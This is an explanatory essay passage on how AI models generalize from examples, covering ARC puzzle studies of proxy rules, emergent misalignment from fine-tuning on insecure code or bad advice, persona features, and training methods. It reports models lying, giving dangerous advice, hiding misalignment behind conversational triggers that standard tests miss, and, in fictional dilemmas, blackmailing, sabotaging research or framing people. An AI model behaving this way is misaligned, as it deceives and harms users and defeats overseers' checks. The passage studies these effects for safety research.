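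Chollet suggested that people could program a machine with human-level skill at ARC "from demonstrations alone", and that it would behave as they expected because it shared their assumptions. People who teach intent by examples hope for nearly the same thing. Chollet called his claim highly speculative, and warned that ARC might be solvable by shortcuts that require no intelligence.

### Sorting the rules behind the answers

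Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, built an easier set of puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. In one task about sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects that have the same shape, and in another it is to keep only the lines that run in the same direction. The 415 people in the final sample saw the grids as images and had three attempts at each. Their average success rate ranged from 83% to 97% across concepts. After solving a puzzle, they described their rule in words.

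Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the same 480 tasks to three reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received each puzzle either as an image or as text in which the digits 0 to 9 stood for colors, and in some runs they could also write and execute Python code. Each model had to give both the finished grid and its rule in words. These are the scores on a first attempt, at a medium setting for reasoning effort:

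| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

Judged only by its answers to the text version, o3 had overtaken people. (Claude's 60.2% rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count.)

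Beger and colleagues then read the rules and sorted them into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the demonstrations and captures the idea the puzzle's author had in mind. A *correct-unintended* rule also fits the demonstrations but relies on something else, so it is a proxy. An *incorrect* rule fails on the demonstrations. For correct answers only, with the models working from text and able to use Python, the shares were:

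| Correct answers from | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

People's figure in the first column is similar to the models' only because so many of the people's descriptions were missing or unclear. Of their descriptions that could be classified, 91.1% were correct-intended. So the models usually found the author's rule when they answered correctly, but they missed it much more often than people did.

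The comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than they are. Moskvichev and colleagues collected no rules from people who failed a puzzle, and they had already excluded 67 of their 482 participants, mostly for empty or nonsensical explanations. Classifying the rules also took judgment. When four members of Beger's team independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Individual classifications are therefore uncertain, but random disagreement is unlikely to explain the 18-percentage-point gap between o3 and people.

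A model's stated rule might also have little to do with how it got its answer. To check, Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid that came with it, leaving out unclear rules and unusable grids. The two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, on both text and images, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the stated rules predict the answers, but it can't prove that a model followed its stated rule, because different rules often produce the same grid.

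### A tie broken by color codes

In one puzzle, the author's rule was to remove the highest and the lowest of several colored shapes. One participant described it in almost those words, and so did Claude. The rule from o3 was to delete all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit every demonstration. Gemini's rule had three steps:

1. Find every connected shape made of non-zero digits.
2. Sort the shapes from smallest to largest, and if two are the same size, put the one with the lower color number first.
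3. Remove the first two shapes and keep the rest.

This rule worked on all the demonstrations. In the text version, 0 stood for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 4 for yellow, so a blue shape came before a red one in numerical order. The designers had assigned the digits arbitrarily, and the colors in a picture have no such order.

The two rules can agree on some grids and differ on others. Suppose three shapes are the same size, with blue at the top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. The author's rule removes blue and red because of their positions, and Gemini's removes them because their numbers, 1 and 2, are lower than yellow's 4. If blue and yellow trade places, the author's rule removes yellow and red, but Gemini's still removes blue and red. The rules also gave different answers on the real test grid, and Gemini's answer was wrong.

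Beger and colleagues classified this rule as correct-unintended because it fits every example Gemini was given. As with grue, which rule is shorter depends on the language used to express it. Comparing two digits is a basic step for a system that reads digits, while finding the highest shape requires it to reconstruct a picture from rows of text. A preference for short rules could therefore have favored the rule based on color numbers, although nobody measured how long the two rules are for Gemini.

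### What a correct answer is worth

Sometimes the unintended rule gives the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colors and the author's rule is to output the middle one. Claude's rule was to take the colors that appear least often, sort them by color number and output the second. That would work for a row of red, green and yellow, which have the numbers 2, 3 and 4. It also happened to work on the test grid, so ordinary scoring counts it as a success.

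A correct answer from o3 is some evidence that it stated the intended rule. In the text runs with Python, o3 stated about 275 correct-intended rules and 137 correct-unintended ones, so the odds in favor of the intended rule were about 2 to 1. The intended rules came with a correct grid 96% of the time, and the unintended ones 55% of the time. A correct grid therefore multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.55, or about 1.7, which raises them to about 3.5 to 1.

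More test grids reveal an unintended rule only if it fails on some of them. In one task, the author wanted solvers to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the shape with the lowest density, meaning the fewest visible cells for the size of the box around it. Other shapes hide part of the bottom one, so this rule fits the demonstrations, and it would have been right on all three test grids. But if a thin cross lay on top of a solid square, Claude's rule would pick the cross.

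When the puzzles were shown as images, a wrong answer was just as poor a guide to the rule a model had inferred. Without Python, o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for about 30% of them. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Their low scores on images therefore reflect their visual perception more than which rules they prefer.

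Across all runs on text, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 tasks, compared with 476 for people. But when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of them. So whether a model states the intended rule or a proxy depends partly on chance.

### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

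ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its puzzles in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to perform on them. They made 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and reviewed all 1,600 by hand. An independent annotator then recognized the intended concept in 96.75% of the puzzles.

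They tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.48%. It scored 83% on "center" but 33% on "count". It solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten for only 23.17%.

Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so we can't tell from their results whether the model usually had a rule that only partly overlapped with the intended one, or knew the intended rule and made mistakes in applying it. A model that knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The results do confirm that success on one or two test grids is weak evidence of success on the rest.

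They also trained a small network from scratch, without any human text. Given three demonstrations per task, it solved 17.59% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77.4%, more than any language model solved with three. More examples can evidently make up for a weaker bias, at least on new grids of the same kind. The best language models needed far fewer examples, which suggests that their earlier training gave them a useful bias. But training on human text doesn't guarantee a useful bias. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger relative of the best model, solved only 10.50%, less than the small network with the same three demonstrations.

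Mondorf and colleagues studied how Qwen3.5-27B groups puzzles internally by recording its activity just after it had read the three demonstrations. A puzzle that recolors the shapes inside a box shares a concept with one that removes the shapes inside a box, and an operation with one that recolors the shapes above a line. The researchers measured how often two puzzles with the same operation, or the same concept, had more similar internal activity than two puzzles without that match, where 50% would be chance. At the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for operation and 64.5% for concept. When they compared only puzzles with similar-looking grids, the figure for operation fell slightly, to 71.6%.

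So the model does seem to form general categories, but they follow operations such as recoloring and removal more closely than the 16 concepts named in the benchmark. Its categories may still resemble people's. The study has no comparable measurement for people, who might also group the puzzles by operation, and eight of the 16 concepts are themselves kinds of action. The evidence is also only a correlation, and nobody has shown that the model relies on these groupings when it answers.

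### Near-complete scores

Newer models score far higher than models did in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the original ARC, and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026 under the organization's standard conditions.

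These scores are evidence that models have become better at finding intended rules, because proxies that often give wrong answers would have lowered them. If unintended rules still fail 45% of the time, as o3's did, a model that scores 97.5% could have used them on at most about 6% of the puzzles, and one that scores 90.4% on at most about 21%. The real shares could be larger if newer models find proxies that fail less often. ARC scores also commonly count a puzzle as solved if either of two answers is right, so a solver with two candidate rules can submit one answer from each, whereas an email assistant can't both delete a message and keep it.

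Beger's team sorted rules only for the models of 2025. A later study of more recent models asked instead whether they could put a rule to different uses. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides completing the usual test grid, each model had to use the same rule in five ways:

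- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

The models completed 63% to 89% of the usual test grids, but they passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. In a set of 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

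Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each test independently would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also didn't measure how often people pass all five. Most tellingly, when a model had written a correct program for the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but then gave a wrong answer on another test, that answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. Each test took place in a new session, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time, or inferred the same rule and failed to apply it. In either case, an assistant could describe its owner's rule correctly and later delete the wrong message.

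Even the intended rule can be unclear about how broadly it applies. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a gray cell, and its position determines the row's new color. Two programmers separately wrote software to generate more examples of ARC puzzles. One kept the three-by-three grids, while the other allowed wider ones and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original demonstrations. The researchers tested the models' programs on the second programmer's broader versions of the puzzles, and only about 3% passed. The researchers reasonably don't count this against the models, since a solver had little reason to guess the broader rules.

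### Cues that people never saw

Gemini could use color numbers because the text contained them, whereas people saw only colors. Beger and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits. The format of the puzzles may therefore explain some of the difference between models and people.

A preliminary experiment suggests that the digits affect newer models' performance too. Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&", which would make no difference to someone looking at the colored picture. GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Beger and colleagues think that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model too closely to the usual digits, and that the model may also be using number shortcuts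 like Gemini's. But unfamiliar symbols may just be harder to process, and the experiment tested only one model.

Models trained on many similar puzzles may learn what puzzle authors usually mean, which is a narrower skill than working out what people mean. The Decoder describes a private test by Guanghan Ning in which Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

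The mailbox owner and her assistant also see different things. She sees a subject line, some text and a few pictures. The assistant may receive the whole message, including technical headers that name the service that sent it. If all 20 newsletters came through the same bulk-mail service, the rule "delete mail from this service" fits her examples, and comparing the names takes a single step. Her bank may use the same service, but she wouldn't think to show the assistant an exception because she doesn't know the service exists.

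## How far does a fine-tuned language model extend its training examples?

In the grid puzzles, each model received its examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Developers who want a lasting change usually use *fine-tuning*, further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. These examples are typically conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants, so fine-tuning is the closest current practice to teaching intent by examples.

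Suppose the mailbox owner fine-tunes her assistant on 500 replies that decline invitations with an invented excuse. She means "turn down invitations politely", but the replies also fit "be an assistant that lies when a lie is convenient". Both rules produce the same replies to invitations, but an assistant that learned the second would also lie to her about deleting an email from her bank if that were convenient. In general, examples from one task fit both "behave this way in this task" and "be the kind of agent that behaves this way", and the second rule affects behavior on every other subject.

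### Insecure code and the security course

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security vulnerabilities that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

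To measure it, they asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. On eight questions picked for showing interesting behavior, 20% of the answers were misaligned. On 48 questions fixed in advance, 6% were.

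Two control datasets help to show what the model learned:

| Training data | User's request | Assistant's code | Misaligned on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure | No |
| Security course | Asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | Insecure, as in the first row | Largely no |

The insecure code can't be the whole cause, because the security-course data contain the same code and have little effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that this is because an assistant could write insecure code for a teacher without having bad intentions.

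Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a learner considers three kinds of assistant, with these invented probabilities:

| Assistant | Starting probability | Chance of insecure code for an ordinary request | Probability after three such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful everywhere | 98.9% | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| Malicious everywhere | 1% | 0.9 | 89.5% |
| Malicious only when coding | 0.1% | 0.9 | 9.0% |

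If the user asks for insecure code for a course, each of the three assistants would supply it with a probability of, say, 0.9, so the answer doesn't change their starting probabilities. The context therefore changes what the same answer is evidence of, and so which concept the learner acquires.

The context doesn't determine how broad the learned concept is. Both malicious assistants explain the insecure code equally well, so their odds stay at 10 to 1, and the broader one wins only because it started out more probable. A model that gives harmful advice about medicine after training on code has apparently generalized as if its prior favored consistent characters over characters with exceptions. (Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, so the comparison is only an analogy.)

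### Misaligned in some conversations

The security-course framing is less effective than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the course data and put ordinary questions inside a prompt that resembled the course requests. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when the questions stood alone. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, so the prompt alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

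The GPT-4.1 result points to "be malicious when the conversation looks like this", a concept between the narrow and the broad one. Dubiński and colleagues produced another intermediate concept by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had extended its examples well beyond recipes, but only in conversations related to fish or the sea.

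A developer who tested this model with standard questions would conclude that it had learned nothing harmful. They would conclude the same about models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as Python strings.

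### Blocking the persona subspace

If a model extends its examples by way of a character, it may already have some internal representation of character before fine-tuning begins. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. The model's internal state at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. A *direction* is a way of changing those numbers together, and a *persona subspace* is a small set of directions associated with character.

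Nadaf had the model generate an answer, then fed the same answer back to it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal state over its words came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and got a set of four directions in that internal state for each subject. The sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style, so the overlap doesn't just reflect tone of voice.

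Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's internal state at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, he added them to the original model while it answered questions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with nothing blocked | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size blocked | 27.5% |
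| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added at the same strengths | None |

The subspace came from the model as it was before this fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created it. Nadaf thinks the results favor an *inference account*, in which bad examples act as evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating. On the rival *accumulation account*, training makes whatever changes reduce errors on the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other subjects.

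The two accounts make different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over more subjects. If the model infers a bad adviser from the examples, bad answers in four unrelated fields should have more effect than the same number in one field, because they are stronger evidence. Simple accumulation gives no reason to expect this extra effect. The probability the model gave to prepared harmful answers rose more than the separate effects of the four subjects could explain. Results from the answers the model wrote itself were less clear. The share that was misaligned was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable, and one combination of only two subjects reached 41.0%.

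### What one model can establish

The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so it had apparently learned neither "behave this way in this task" nor the broader rule. Blocking the subspace may have removed its ability to represent a bad adviser. The score is hard to interpret, though, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, and anything that raised those ratings everywhere would also lower the score.

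Removing the subspace from a model after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. The subspace seems to matter more for learning the behavior than for expressing it, although the later removal may have been a weaker intervention.

These results come from one model of one size, and Nadaf claims nothing beyond it. The security-course control also didn't work in this model. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions fine-tuned on the course data. The expected difference appeared only in the calculated direction of the first training step, and it was small. The study is good evidence that a representation of character can carry misalignment from one subject to another in this model, but weak evidence that the model inferred bad intentions from insecure code.

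It also does not show where the subspace came from. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been trained to act as an assistant, and that training could have created or sharpened the directions.

### Characters learned from text

Other studies also suggest that pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, supplies something like a prior over characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarizes the *persona selection model*, which proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Silently inserting security holes fits a malicious or subversive character better than it fits a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model toward the malicious character.

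In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of its training. A direction for an "evil" character was already usable after about 0.22% of pretraining. Adding it to the finished assistant still made the assistant's answers more evil, so later training had not replaced it. OLMo-3-7B is a different and smaller model than Nadaf's, but the result shows that such directions can exist before a model becomes an assistant.

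Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect of insecure code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Using a tool they trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, they searched the model for internal features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

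Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment even when they trained with reinforcement learning. Reward scores contain far less information than written examples, so most of the description of a malicious character must have come from the model itself. One would expect this if the character were already in the model and took little information to specify, like the approval rule in a mail program that already has a model of its owner.

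In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Further training on this text did not reliably bring out such characters, as one might expect it to if pretraining text supplies them. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did bring them out reliably. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the format or the machine-written phrasing matters as well as the subject. The persona account could explain this, because a story about a villain is not evidence about the assistant in the way that the assistant's own answers are. But nobody has tested the format and the phrasing separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

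### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, attribute the breadth of the misalignment to similarity between test questions and the training data, rather than to the model's character. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 model-dataset combinations. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to switch on a general evil character.

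This is a serious problem for the crude version of the persona account, but less of a problem for a version in which the character appears mainly in conversations that resemble the training data, as it did with the fishing trip. Distance from the training data also can't be the full explanation, because it can predict where a change will spread but not why the change is toward harm. The secure-code control uses the same requests as the insecure data, so any given question is equally far from both sets of requests, yet only the insecure data produce broad misalignment.

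Another possibility is that fine-tuning erodes the training that made the model safe. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* takes this view in its subtitle, and Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests as after fine-tuning one that had. The first version had still learned to be helpful, so fine-tuning could have eroded its helpfulness.

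Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in 100 different roles. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Much of the change therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind, but insecure code adds to it.

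Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues did find it in smaller models trained on bad advice, at rates of 17% to 35%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that dataset details can be misleading. In its experiments, the lengths of the answers largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost immediately.

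Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that each explanation is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so we can't use the existing results to choose between them. The persona and similarity accounts could both be right. The persona account seems to best explain why the same code has different effects in different contexts, and similarity seems to best predict which questions the effect will reach.

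### Can a trait be an inductive bias?

A skeptic could accept these findings but object to calling them inductive bias. In machine learning, the term usually refers to low-level tendencies, such as the bias of untrained networks toward simple functions. "Follows the developer's intent" describes an agent, and nobody has shown how to derive a bias toward such an agent from a bias toward short descriptions or small parameters. The skeptic would say that using the same term for both is a metaphor that makes a poorly understood phenomenon sound familiar.

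Mitchell's definition of bias doesn't support the restriction, because it sets no limit on how high-level a bias can be. To test whether a trait counts as a bias, one can keep the examples fixed, change something about the learner, and check whether the trait changes while the fit stays about the same. Nadaf's blocked model isn't a clean case, because it stopped fitting the examples. In a cleaner case, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same insecure code at 3% of the original learning rate (the size of each training step). This eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. A low-level setting changed how far the model extended its examples, so the two levels are connected, though no theory yet explains how.

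The skeptic is right that the label explains nothing by itself. Like explaining a proxy by its simplicity, saying that a model became malicious because it had a bias toward malicious characters is circular unless someone measures the bias before fine-tuning and uses it to predict the result. Li's distances partly meet this standard. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But these predictions use distances and patterns of activity, and showing that the patterns correspond to a trait people would recognize requires a further argument.

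Some traits may also be too vague to describe a model's bias. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. A bias toward "misalignment" would then be several biases, and the same could be true of "following developer intent".

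None of these experiments tested that trait. They mostly tested whether bad examples produce a bad character. Good examples fit more than one character. An assistant that does what its developers intended, one that does whatever earns a high rating, and one that behaves well only in conversations resembling its training would all give the same answers in training. If pretraining does supply a prior over characters, it makes some of these three more likely than others, but nobody has measured which is most likely.

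## Can designers specify the learner's bias themselves?

If a learner's inductive bias determines which concept it acquires, designers might try to choose the bias. They could write it down as a prior or teach it with examples of good generalization. Either way, they still have to convey what they mean, now for the bias instead of the concept.

### A prior for choosing priors

Suppose the designers of the email assistant write a prior that gives "delete whatever the owner would approve deleting" a probability of 0.9. To update that prior with Bayes' rule, the assistant must calculate how likely each example is if the hypothesis is true, and it can't do that without working out which messages the owner would approve deleting. The designers would have to supply a working definition of what she would approve, and they turned to examples because they didn't have one. They can still write down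 partial beliefs, as LeCun's team did for handwritten digits. For example, "keep urgent mail" would save the bank's warning, but it wouldn't help with a birthday greeting from an aunt the owner has never answered.

Teaching the bias takes more data but no definition. Suppose the designers collect 500 other people's mailboxes, each with 20 deleted messages followed by the owner's decisions about the next 1,000. The assistant has to learn how to get from the 20 messages to the decisions. Write M for these mailboxes, and B₁ and B₂ for two candidate biases:

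P(B₁ | M) / P(B₂ | M) = [P(M | B₁) / P(M | B₂)] × [P(B₁) / P(B₂)]

This is the earlier equation for comparing two rules, with biases in place of rules. B₁ might be "look for the rule this owner would endorse", and B₂ "look for the rule a typical owner would endorse". If the 500 owners are all fairly typical, both biases predict the owners' decisions equally well, so the odds don't change. The biases make different predictions for an unusual owner, such as a journalist who wants to keep every press release.

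The starting odds, P(B₁) / P(B₂), come from a prior over priors. The designers could try to teach that too, with examples of good and bad ways of learning from mailboxes, but what the machine learned from those examples would depend on a further prior. This sequence of priors always ends in some fact about the machine that nobody taught it by example, because training has to begin with a particular network, a way of setting its first parameters and a rule for changing them. A designer could write one procedure that handles every level at once, but that procedure would then be the starting point.

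Teaching a bias can still be useful despite this. Human learning also starts from facts about brains that nobody chose, and people still pick up one another's concepts. The owner supplies only 20 decisions, while the 500 mailboxes contain 500,000 that bear on how to generalize, so a poor starting point may do less damage when the machine learns a bias from the mailboxes than when it learns from the owner alone. The starting point needs to lead the machine from the lessons it gets to the concept its designers intended.

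### Training on the cases where rules differ

Designers can depend less on the bias if they train on cases where the competing rules disagree, but they normally have to think of the competing rule first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a method that avoids this requirement by using *regret*, the difference between the best reward available in a situation and the reward the agent gets.

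Suppose one message in 10,000 is a fraud warning, and the assistant scores 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake. An assistant that deletes the fraud warnings and gets everything else right averages 0.9999. Training that accepts any average within 0.001 of the best could stop there. But the assistant's regret on each fraud warning is 1. If a second program, the *adversary*, picks training messages to make regret as large as possible, it will keep picking fraud warnings until the assistant stops deleting them.

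The paper proves in general that training for average reward can produce an agent that pursues a proxy if the cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimize the largest regret an adversary can cause. The paper also proves that an agent within ε of that minimum will be within ε of the best possible reward after any distribution shift, provided the adversary could have chosen the new situations.

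In the experiments, a simulated mouse moved through three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one kind and usually on a dish in another, so "go to the corner" and "go to the dish" were proxies. The third kind usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the mazes that separated the proxy from the intended goal had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on separating mazes.

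With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the agents needed about 10% separating mazes to learn the intended goal in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. With an adversary, 1% was enough in the corner environment for every version of the method. The strongest version kept a store of high-regret mazes, made small changes to them, and used a program that calculated the best possible reward in each. Agents trained with this version learned the intended goal in all three environments, even when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

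Most real tasks have no program that calculates the best possible reward, so a more practical version compared the agent's current reward with the highest it had ever earned in the same maze. This failed in the key environment. Separating mazes there had only three chests, so the agent rarely did well in them by chance, and the method underestimated how much reward it was missing and neglected those mazes. Ordinary training did better in this environment than the version that edited mazes based on these estimates.

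The method also assumes a reliable reward in the separating cases, and the researchers warn that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. An adversary could write thousands of odd messages for the email assistant, but it couldn't calculate regret until the owner labeled each one with what she wanted done, including messages she had never thought about. For any message the adversary can't produce, the assistant's inductive bias still determines the response.

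### Giving reasons with the examples

A stated reason can distinguish between rules that fit the same example. Suppose an owner who follows the newsletter rule would give the reason "because it's a newsletter" for 90% of deletions, and one who follows the never-answered rule would give it for 1%. Hearing that reason once favors the newsletter rule by 90 to 1, while any number of unexplained deletions that fit both rules would leave the odds unchanged.

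*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compares classifiers trained with and without explanations on small sets of examples. The researchers expected a classifier that had learned the suggested reasons to be able to apply them to other datasets. The classifiers trained with explanations generalized better, even when explanations were sparse. Accuracy on other datasets is only indirect evidence that a classifier uses the suggested reasons, but it is better evidence than accuracy on more data from the same source.

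Anthropic tried something similar with a language model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

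For another version of the training data, they generated the answers under extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every scenario, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning. Fine-tuning on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%. (The reasoning was part of the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking step.)

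A third dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, resembled the test even less. About 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasoning. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, whereas training on scenarios close to the test had mostly improved results on the test itself.

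These experiments fit the idea that reasons narrow down the rule, but the answers with more reasoning may also have differed in tone and care. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results in a subset of the comparisons after cutting every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the number of conversations doesn't seem to explain the difference. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

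In the last and most important step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The good reasons therefore came from a model that could already interpret the constitution roughly as its designers wished. Anthropic wrote the principles, but Claude's existing bias determined how it applied them to a particular copyright dispute or family quarrel.

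### Supplying the principles first

Developers can also train a model on documents about the intended principles before giving it examples of behavior. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as changing the model's prior expectations about how an AI behaves. In one comparison, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

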